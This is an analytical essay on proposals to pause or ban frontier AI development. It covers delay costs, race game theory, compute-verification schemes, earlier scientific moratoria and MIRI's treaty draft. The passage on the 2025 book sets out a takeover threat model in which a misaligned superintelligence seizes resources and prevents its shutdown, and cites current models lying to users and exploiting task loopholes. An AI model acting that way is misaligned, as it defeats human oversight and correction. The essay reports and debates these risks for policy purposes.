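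Governments could also limit the jump directly. If each run could be at most 1.5 times as large as the previous record, developers would need two steps to use up a 2.2-fold overhang, and they could test the first model before training the second. A halt that covered chip production would let fewer chips accumulate, but at a much greater cost to the rest of the economy. Neither measure would stop researchers from developing better algorithms in smaller experiments while large runs are forbidden. Bostrom counts better algorithms as a second kind of overhang. A 2.2-fold jump in compute could therefore bring a larger jump in ability than the added compute alone would.

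Overhang is a good reason not to pause briefly and then remove every limit. It is a weaker objection to a halt that is lifted gradually, which is closer to what Manheim proposed.

### What a pause would cost

The most serious harm from delay is that people who might have benefited from advanced AI will die before it arrives. Bostrom cites a figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide from disease, ageing and other causes, and he hopes that a superintelligence could prevent most of them. Pausing today's models would do much less harm than that in the short run. He notes that new treatments have to pass clinical trials and reach patients around the world, so even very capable AI would probably not lower death rates quickly. But a six-month halt would also delay every later step, and most of the harm would come at the end of that process.

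If AI would eventually add one percentage point a year to economic growth, a year's delay would also leave incomes about 1 per cent lower in every later year than they would otherwise have been. Bostrom draws on work by the economist Charles Jones, who finds that the risk worth taking for faster growth depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Jones finds the tolerable risk much higher if AI also saves lives. Someone who already takes several holidays gains little from another, but would probably still place a high value on another decade of healthy life.

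A delay would harm some people more than others. A healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years for a cure, while many people in their eighties cannot. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want superintelligence early, unless they care more about their grandchildren's safety than about their own chances.

A pause could also concentrate power. A limit on larger training runs would let smaller companies catch up with the leaders but not overtake them, and the leaders would go on selling the best permitted models. The leaders could also more easily afford the lawyers and auditors that a complicated rule would require. Bostrom warns that if a government exempted national security work, development might move from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight.

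Belrose was more worried about a pause that succeeded. She put the chance of tyranny at about 30 to 40 per cent if governments enforced a global pause, because she thought they would probably need a world government to do it. She put the risk from misaligned AI at only 1 to 2 per cent, which made an enforced pause look far worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Somebody who put the AI risk at 50 per cent could accept her estimate of tyranny and still favour a pause. Manheim also rejected the estimate itself, because treaties had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world government. The disagreement depends largely on what enforcement would require of rival states, some of which might cheat.

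Calls for a pause could also distract legislators, who have limited time. Some critics of the 2023 letter thought that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from present harms. Companies might welcome a debate about hypothetical machines if it delayed rules for their current products.

Supporters of a pause can answer that attention is not fixed, since an alarming warning may interest people who would otherwise have ignored the subject. A bill that only limited training would still not help someone wrongly refused a loan by an existing AI system. That is a reason to pass other laws as well, but it does not show that the limit would fail to prevent a later catastrophe.

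### How much safety would justify a year's delay

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Under these assumptions, launching increases the average person's expected lifespan if the risk of failure is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

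In practice, nobody has to choose between now and never. To compare launching now with launching in a year, let *p* be the risk of catastrophe now and *q* the risk a year later. Bostrom represents a life expectancy of 40 years by a constant yearly death rate of one in 40, so about 97.5 per cent of people survive the wait. The expected years of life are:

Launch now: (1 − *p*) × 1,400

Launch in a year: 1 + 0.975 × (1 − *q*) × 1,400

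If the risk now is 20 per cent, launching immediately gives an average of 1,120 years. Waiting a year gives the same average if the risk at launch, *q*, falls to about 18 per cent. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about two percentage points, or a tenth of the original risk. If the risk now is 5 per cent, the delay must reduce it by 2.3 points, or almost half. If the risk is below about 2.4 per cent, even removing it entirely would not justify a year's delay.

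*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives the best length of delay when safety improves steadily. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls at the same rate, the best delay is more than nine years. The result also depends on how much people value the distant future. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent of its level each year, an immediate launch is best in Bostrom's basic model, but discounting future years of life at 3 per cent a year makes the best delay 29 years.

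The constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Most of the people in Bostrom's average are young enough to survive a year's delay easily. Their death rate would rise as they aged, so the exaggeration is smaller for a delay of several decades.

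The table shows the results of the same method under other assumptions, with a starting risk of 20 per cent throughout. The last two rows use illustrative figures for the importance of future people and the danger from other catastrophes.

| Assumptions | Cut in risk needed to justify one year |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's figures | 2.0 percentage points |
| Bostrom's figures, but 0.75 per cent of people die during the year | 0.5 points |
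| Bostrom's figures, but success raises remaining life expectancy only to 60 years | 0.3 points |
| Bostrom's figures, but future people together matter nine times as much as present people | 0.2 points |
| Only humanity's long-term survival matters, and superintelligence would remove other extinction risks of 0.1 per cent a year | 0.08 points |

Counting future people changes the answer because most of them would lose almost nothing if superintelligence arrived a year late, but everything if humanity died out. If humanity could last a billion years and faced no other dangers, a year's delay would lose only about a billionth of its future, so cutting the risk of extinction by less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point would justify the delay. Other dangers make the required cut considerably larger, since humanity could also be wiped out while it waits. In *A simple model of AGI deployment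 risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his main calculation, and readers criticised him for it. One compared his approach to advising somebody who wants to live and does not care how many others die. The reader added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the approach as a complete moral view and was examining one part of a larger question. In the discussion of the paper, a defender observed that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, though this does not show that they are right to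 do so.

Because the calculation adds up expected years of life, a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies counts as exactly as bad as the certain death of 20 per cent of the population. This is odd even if only living people count. Many people would refuse to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, and they may feel much the same about the gamble. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he recommends preparing for a brief pause at the end.

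None of these figures measures how much a real pause would reduce the risk. If a year of safety research cut the risk from 20 to 18 per cent, the delay would roughly break even on Bostrom's figures and would be clearly worthwhile on the others in the table. If overhang or a badly designed law increased the risk, the delay would be a mistake on all the figures. Giving more weight to future generations would then strengthen the case against the pause, because they would have the most to lose.

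## Whether a moratorium could be verified and enforced

A moratorium would require several companies and at least two governments to stop at the same time, whereas Bostrom's calculations treat humanity as if it could decide together when to launch. A common objection is that whoever stops will lose to whoever does not. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts".

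### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and each country's outcome has an illustrative score from 0 to 10. If both pause, each gets 6. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of getting 10 or 2, which averages 6. A catastrophe gives both 0.

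If any race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, every payoff that involves racing shrinks by a fifth. The US payoff comes first in each cell:

| 20 per cent risk | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 6, 6 | 1.6, 8 |
| US races | 8, 1.6 | 4.8, 4.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China pauses, the United States gets 8 by racing and 6 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 4.8 by racing and 1.6 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 4.8, although each would get 6 if both paused.

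The game changes if the risk is 50 per cent:

| 50 per cent risk | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| US races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now the United States has no reason to race if China has paused, because it would get 5 instead of 6. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, which gets it 3, than by pausing, which gets it 1. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, or outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. Either both pause or both race. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game at a risk of 40 per cent, where racing alone is worth exactly 6, the same as pausing together.

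*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a coordination game, or "trust dilemma". *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, instead treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a coordination game. Which game describes the race depends on how large the danger is, and in practice on how large each government believes it is. In September 2026 Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A president who believes that will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma regardless of the actual risk.

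Verification helps in different ways in the two games. In the 50 per cent case, the United States should pause only if it thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to pause too, and inspections could give it that confidence. If *r* is the likelihood that China pauses, pausing is worth 6*r* + 1(1 − *r*) on average and racing is worth 5*r* + 3(1 − *r*), and the two are equal when *r* is 2/3.

In the 20 per cent case, the United States would race even if it were certain that China had paused, so inspections help only if cheating has a consequence. Suppose each side resumes racing as soon as it catches the other, before the cheat has gained anything. Cheating then yields 8 if inspectors miss it and 4.8 if they find it. Once the chance of detection exceeds 62.5 per cent, cheating is worth less on average than the 6 from an honest pause. Inspectors could therefore miss some violations and still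 deter cheating, but they would have to find the others before the cheat had built the system.

### China's position and the size of the lead

China's government has publicly rejected American calls to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow down. Two days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about his appeal. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI industry. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that senior executives in Chinese AI companies have generally not advocated slowing down as a safety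 measure.

However, Guo was responding to American executives, and the question put to him mentioned their fear that a Chinese lead could "pose grave danger" to the world. His answer suggests that China will not slow down on those terms, but it is weaker evidence of how China would respond to an agreement that bound both countries equally. China's cyberspace regulator has also updated its AI safety framework, which now stresses the need to monitor whether the technology could develop beyond people's ability to control it.

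Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the lag at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined. CAISI's ratings, which place the models on a common scale, imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model would solve half the time.

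Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described it as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent in October. The best models can score within a few per cent of each other and still be many months apart if the tests are too easy to separate them. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems where GPT-5.5 scored 100. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with unpublished problems, V4 scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old.

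If the lag is seven months, a six-month halt by American companies alone would use up most of their lead, provided Chinese developers kept up their pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers probably could not. They learn a lot from American models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk estimates that without distillation and other ways of following American work, they would be 13 to 14 months behind, because the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power.

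A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the compute used for leading models grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple the productivity of each operation, the combined growth is fifteenfold, so a 16-fold advantage is worth about a year. However, ChinaTalk considered slower development and delayed releases, and a complete halt would give up more of the lead. There is also little evidence about how much distillation helps. The argument makes a unilateral pause of a few months look less reckless than Sacks suggested, but it would not justify a pause of several years.

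The lag may now be growing. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, create a separate problem for a moratorium. Since January 2026 the best of them have lagged the leading closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. Once developers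 release such a model, they cannot recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. After a halt, anyone with modest hardware could therefore continue to adapt the models people had already downloaded.

### How inspectors could check a training run

In the same month as the open letter, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check one another's large training runs without seeing the developers' secrets. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model. His system would work as follows:

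1. Governments track advanced AI chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know who owns each one. This is feasible because only a few companies can make them.
2. At random times, software built into each chip saves a copy of the part of the AI model in its memory and records a short digital fingerprint of it. If the times were predictable, a developer could swap in harmless data just beforehand.
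3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
5. The developer shows which training run produced each fingerprint. Inspectors test whether the record is genuine, for example by repeating parts of the training, and then check whether the run broke the rules.

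Inspectors would not have to examine every chip, only enough of them to find one that took part in each forbidden run. Shavit works out the number for a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. To finish such a run in 30 days, a developer would need about 1,300 of these chips, or 0.013 per cent of the total. About one in twenty of them would not have saved a copy by then, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip contains evidence is about 0.012 per cent. If inspectors examine 19,000 chips a month, their chance of finding at least one with evidence is:

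1 − (1 − 0.00012)^19,000 ≈ 0.9

That comes to about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job needs 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The workload rises in proportion to the number of chips and falls as the smallest forbidden training run gets larger, so a limit of 10^26 operations would need only about 23 inspectors. A 90 per cent chance of detection would be well over the 62.5 per cent that was enough in the prisoner's dilemma above.

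Shavit presented this as an outline with several unsolved problems. The calculation guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, which inspectors cannot easily distinguish from training, so governments would have to exempt some chips at first. Inspectors also could not detect copies of a finished model.

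### What exists and what still needs development

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of verification, drawing on 18 expert interviews. It considers rules on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Method | How it would work | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they have run | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
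| Devices on the links between chips | Inspectors compare the data traffic with the work the owner has declared | Could fit existing chips, but engineers still have to design and test suitable devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to start, but of uncertain effectiveness |
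| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Has precedents, but depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another's AI programmes | Has precedents, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Governments would need little preparation to start using the verification methods that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but many of the devices required did not exist yet, and nobody had tested any of them against a state trying to cheat.

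A verification system built into hardware would take at least roughly as long to establish as new chips take to replace old ones. If every new AI chip had the necessary features from a certain date, and the world's total AI computing power grew 2.5 times a year, older chips would still provide 40 per cent of the total after one year and about 6 per cent after three. Even 6 per cent could be enough for a very large training run, so inspectors would have to fit external devices to the remaining chips or take them out of use. Engineers would also have to finish the design work before the three years began. If the moratorium restricted chip production, replacement would take longer.

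Governments could ask owners to register their data centres much sooner. The largest ones are hard to hide, because satellites can photograph them and they use a lot of electricity. However, a developer willing to wait does not need a large one. By Shavit's estimate, 314 H100 chips working at full efficiency could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a year, and about 4,000 could complete one of 1.3 × 10^26. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, because secret sites would be difficult to detect.

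Whistleblowers could expose a secret site that inspectors had missed. A government would struggle to run a large project without engineers, electricians and managers knowing something about it. But a small team of loyal staff might keep the secret, and an authoritarian state can punish whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

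Enforcement is a separate problem from detection. A government can fine or prosecute a company within its borders, but against another state it would mostly have to threaten to resume its own development or stop supplying chips. Recent experience suggests that cutting off chips has some effect. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases after losing access to advanced chips. But DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips, and the threat will weaken as China produces more of its own. Governments could also build chips that inspectors can switch off remotely. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any shutdown, since otherwise one government could disable another's computers.

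### Why compute thresholds erode

Even perfect inspections would enforce only the rule as written, and a fixed limit on training compute permits more capable models every year. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, meaning the ability a developer gets from each operation, improves threefold a year. After *t* years, a run at the limit would achieve what originally required this much compute:

limit × 3^*t*

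After two years the factor is 3 × 3, or nine, so a model trained with 10^25 operations would match one that needed 9 × 10^25 when the rule began. To keep ability at the original level, regulators would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10^24. On Shavit's assumptions, inspectors would then need about 2,100 people instead of 232 to find the much smaller runs, and a violator could complete a forbidden run in a year with only 35 H100 chips.

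Epoch AI's estimates for individual models suggest that this erosion is already large. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch's index of abilities. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, little more than a quarter as many, and scores 148. If governments had fixed the limit at GPT-4's training compute in 2023, Moonshot could still have legally trained Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model. Kimi K2.5 also falls below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations.

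A global moratorium could slow progress by restricting developers' ability to learn from the outputs of larger models and test new ideas in large runs. Developers could still look for improvements in small experiments, so regulators would probably have to revise the limit regularly and test what models can do, including models below the limit.

Distributed training also makes the limit harder to enforce. A developer can split a run among several sites that each train a copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates. The total compute still counts towards the limit, but each site looks small. Several companies could also contribute chips to one forbidden run, perhaps on their government's orders, so that an audit of any one company would find little. Shavit proposes sampling chips from all owners as if they belonged to a single one, which works only for chips that inspectors can track.

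Developers can also improve a model's performance without further training, by giving it more computing power when it answers, and a limit on training would not restrict this. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before they reply, and an AI agent can work for hours. In its hacking tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt and measured how much further the models got as they used more.

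If a moratorium let companies keep running existing models for customers, inspectors would also have to distinguish that use from training. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit how quickly chips can exchange data, because speed matters more for large-scale training than for running a finished model. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

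### Earlier scientific moratoria

The Future of Life Institute argued in the open letter that society had paused other dangerous technologies. Its examples included human cloning, changes to DNA that children would inherit (germline modification), and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly. None of these pauses involved inspections like those Shavit proposed.

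The moratorium on recombinant DNA, which the institute also cited, is the most encouraging precedent. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They had no legal power to enforce the request, but there is no record of a scientist breaking the moratorium. It lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding rules for the researchers it funded. A year later, scientists in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene broke those rules by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

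Some gain-of-function research has been paused twice. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers agreed to suspend experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They had planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year. In October 2014, the US government suspended funding for some experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. This halt lasted until December 2017, although officials exempted about half of the affected projects. It applied only to research funded by the US government, so other laboratories could continue without violating it.

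The halt on germline modification depended on national laws, funding rules and scientific opinion. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited twin girls, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He had confided in several foreign scientists beforehand, but none of them alerted the public, which suggests that a moratorium relying on whistleblowers could miss violations.

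Among precedents for a moratorium, human reproductive cloning has the longest record. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to refrain from it. Many countries later banned reproductive cloning, though the United States has no federal ban and a 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding. A company founded by a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

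Cloning a person is dangerous for the child and offers little profit or military advantage, so few people have wanted to do it. Advanced AI offers a great deal of both. The recombinant DNA moratorium covered valuable research, but scientists expected to resume soon. Most of them also depended on public funders who could enforce the later rules, whereas AI developers raise most of their money privately. Promises without inspections have worked poorly where states expected a military advantage. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and secretly continued a huge weapons programme.

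AI is easier to control than human gene editing in one respect. He Jiankui needed only a small laboratory to edit human embryos, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers. Inspectors could count those chips, which would be useful as long as dangerous models still needed that many.

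## From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence, 2023 to 2025

Governments must agree on what to halt and for how long before inspectors can enforce a halt. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. Others already wanted a longer one. By October 2025 the institute was calling for a ban on superintelligence with no fixed end.

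### Yudkowsky's worldwide shutdown

On 29 March 2023, the day the open letter became public, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME that large training runs should stop everywhere and indefinitely. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies the danger of superhuman AI. He expected that anyone who built superhuman AI under conditions like those of 2023 would kill everybody on Earth. He preferred a six-month pause to none, but he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least 30 years, about half the time researchers had taken to get from the idea of AI to the models of 2023.

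Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap as algorithms improved, since a fixed cap becomes less effective when training requires less compute. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. He considered allowing models trained only on biology, but would have dropped that exception if it complicated the agreement.

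The most criticized part of Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was its proposal for enforcement. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if its owner had never joined the agreement, and to run some risk of nuclear war. The article came up at a White House press briefing. One reader in a forum discussion saw its call for pre-emptive strikes as a warning against naive utilitarianism.

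Some people thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes. He explained two days later that he meant conventional strikes, which the other country might answer with nuclear weapons. He argued that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that countries should announce in advance what would make them attack, because uncertainty about this had helped start both world wars. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

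Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the precedent doesn't cover the hardest case, an attack on a nuclear power's data centre. Such an attack makes sense only for a government that fears the AI more than the retaliation. A government that put the risk from AI at a few per cent might fear the retaliation more, and the other side would probably know that. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

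### Pausing until a condition is met

PauseAI, a campaign group that began in 2023, kept the letter's threshold but dropped the six-month limit. In its October 2024 proposal, the group asked for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people knew how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). It urged individual countries, especially the United States, to start immediately, and suggested that California could act alone. It also wanted a global agreement, because it did not expect any country to give up its competitive advantage for long.

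By then, several companies were selling models stronger than GPT-4, which made it a poor threshold for a pause. In a revised proposal in February 2025, PauseAI (2025) asked instead for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". This wording will not go out of date, but somebody has to decide which systems it covers.

Other proposals tried to turn the demand into a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* (March 2025) proposed a treaty under which countries would pause only once government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. TIME's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* said that many people found an immediate global pause politically unpalatable because human-level AI might be a long way off and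 existing AI was useful. It added that a breakthrough could also bring human-level AI within months, so governments needed the rules ready beforehand.

A conditional treaty is easier to sign because it requires little of governments at first, but MIRI's researchers rejected waiting because the institutes might not recognise the danger in time. They added that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.

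### The argument of the 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers or write chosen goals into them.
2. Training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks makes it good at pursuing goals.
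3. Those goals will probably differ from the ones its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, for example, but humans invented contraception.
4. A superintelligence with other goals would have reasons to take resources that people need, and to stop people from switching it off or building a rival.
5. It would win such a conflict, because it would be far better than people at planning and inventing technology.
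6. People could not learn from the mistake, because they would be dead.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that everyone must stop trying to build superintelligence. Its argument covers only AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, so the book does not claim that safe superintelligence is impossible.

Few researchers dispute the first step. As evidence for the third, MIRI's researchers point out that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, even though developers try to prevent this. This shows that training is unreliable, but a model that cheats on a programming test will not necessarily seek power.

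The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection in a review, arguing that an AI with somewhat wrong goals would not necessarily want to take over, and that developers have much finer control over training than evolution had over humans. For instance, they can examine a system's behaviour and retrain it. Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible* (2025). She thought that its case depended on AI becoming much more capable very suddenly, and that the authors did too little to show that it would. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from the failures of systems too weak to kill anyone.

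Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that even gradual progress eventually produces a first system that could take over, and that no earlier test reproduces this situation. The main question is how well safety methods that worked on the last system that could not take over would work on the first that could. If the two systems are nearly alike, the methods would probably still work, although a system might behave differently once it had the opportunity to take over. These objections are good reasons to doubt that disaster is nearly certain, but they do not show that the risk is small.

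Another objection is that AI could do the alignment research, which would make a long halt unnecessary. MIRI's researchers reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on.

They also argue that a halt would be justified even if Yudkowsky and Soares were far too pessimistic, because no government should accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. By Bostrom's method, a 30-year wait would not be worthwhile for people alive today even if it completely removed a 10 per cent risk, because far more than a tenth of them would die before it ended. The wait could easily be worthwhile if future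 generations count too.

### A treaty to enforce the halt

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty draft with commentary. The book's website has a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The November draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
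| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site and may use only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

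The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and about a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it. The treaty would let companies run their existing models but not train many of them again, whereas the 2023 letter would still have let any company train a model as powerful as GPT-4. The treaty sets the lower limit on further training because anyone can already download some of these models.

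The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would reach the monitored level in about a week:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds

They would take two years to reach the forbidden level. In 2025 they cost about $500,000, so few hobbyists would be affected.

Each country would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find its larger clusters, put them in declared facilities and register their location, type and number. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The researchers think that clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, but that those with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. This gap is serious because 100 hidden H100s could reach the forbidden level in about four months. Inspectors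 could use various methods to check declared chips, but undeclared chips would have to be found first.

The draft also restricts research, which the 2023 letter did not. The restrictions cover work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips, but not applications such as medical diagnosis. The researchers call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but without them, better algorithms would soon undermine the limit on compute. Governments would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. They might manage this for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies, but millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a small group with a new approach might need only ordinary computers.

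The United States and China would initially form the executive council, which would decide by consensus. A surprise inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's approval, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on the threat of what the draft calls "protective actions".

These are the legal counterpart of the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed. Except in emergencies, countries would start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre, whether or not the country concerned had joined the agreement. An attacker would have to publish its reasons, use proportionate force and stop once the threat was gone. The researchers cite the Israeli and American strikes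 on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Iran, like Iraq, had no nuclear weapons, so the strikes are weak evidence of what would happen if China or the United States, which both have them, cheated.

The treaty would have no expiry date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would remain subject to attack if it pursued superintelligence. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong incentive to ignore these requirements.

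The researchers suggest that the restrictions could be lifted once alignment research had produced years of successful results, experts agreed that its methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. A cautious, globally monitored project might then develop the technology. They leave the details open, and the articles of the treaty contain no such test. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also finds it unclear what conditions should determine when countries relax such limits. Under the draft's voting rules, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place by refusing to amend it.

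The researchers accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering America's lead and creating powers that a government could abuse. They think racing is worse, partly because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and strong public support for going ahead.

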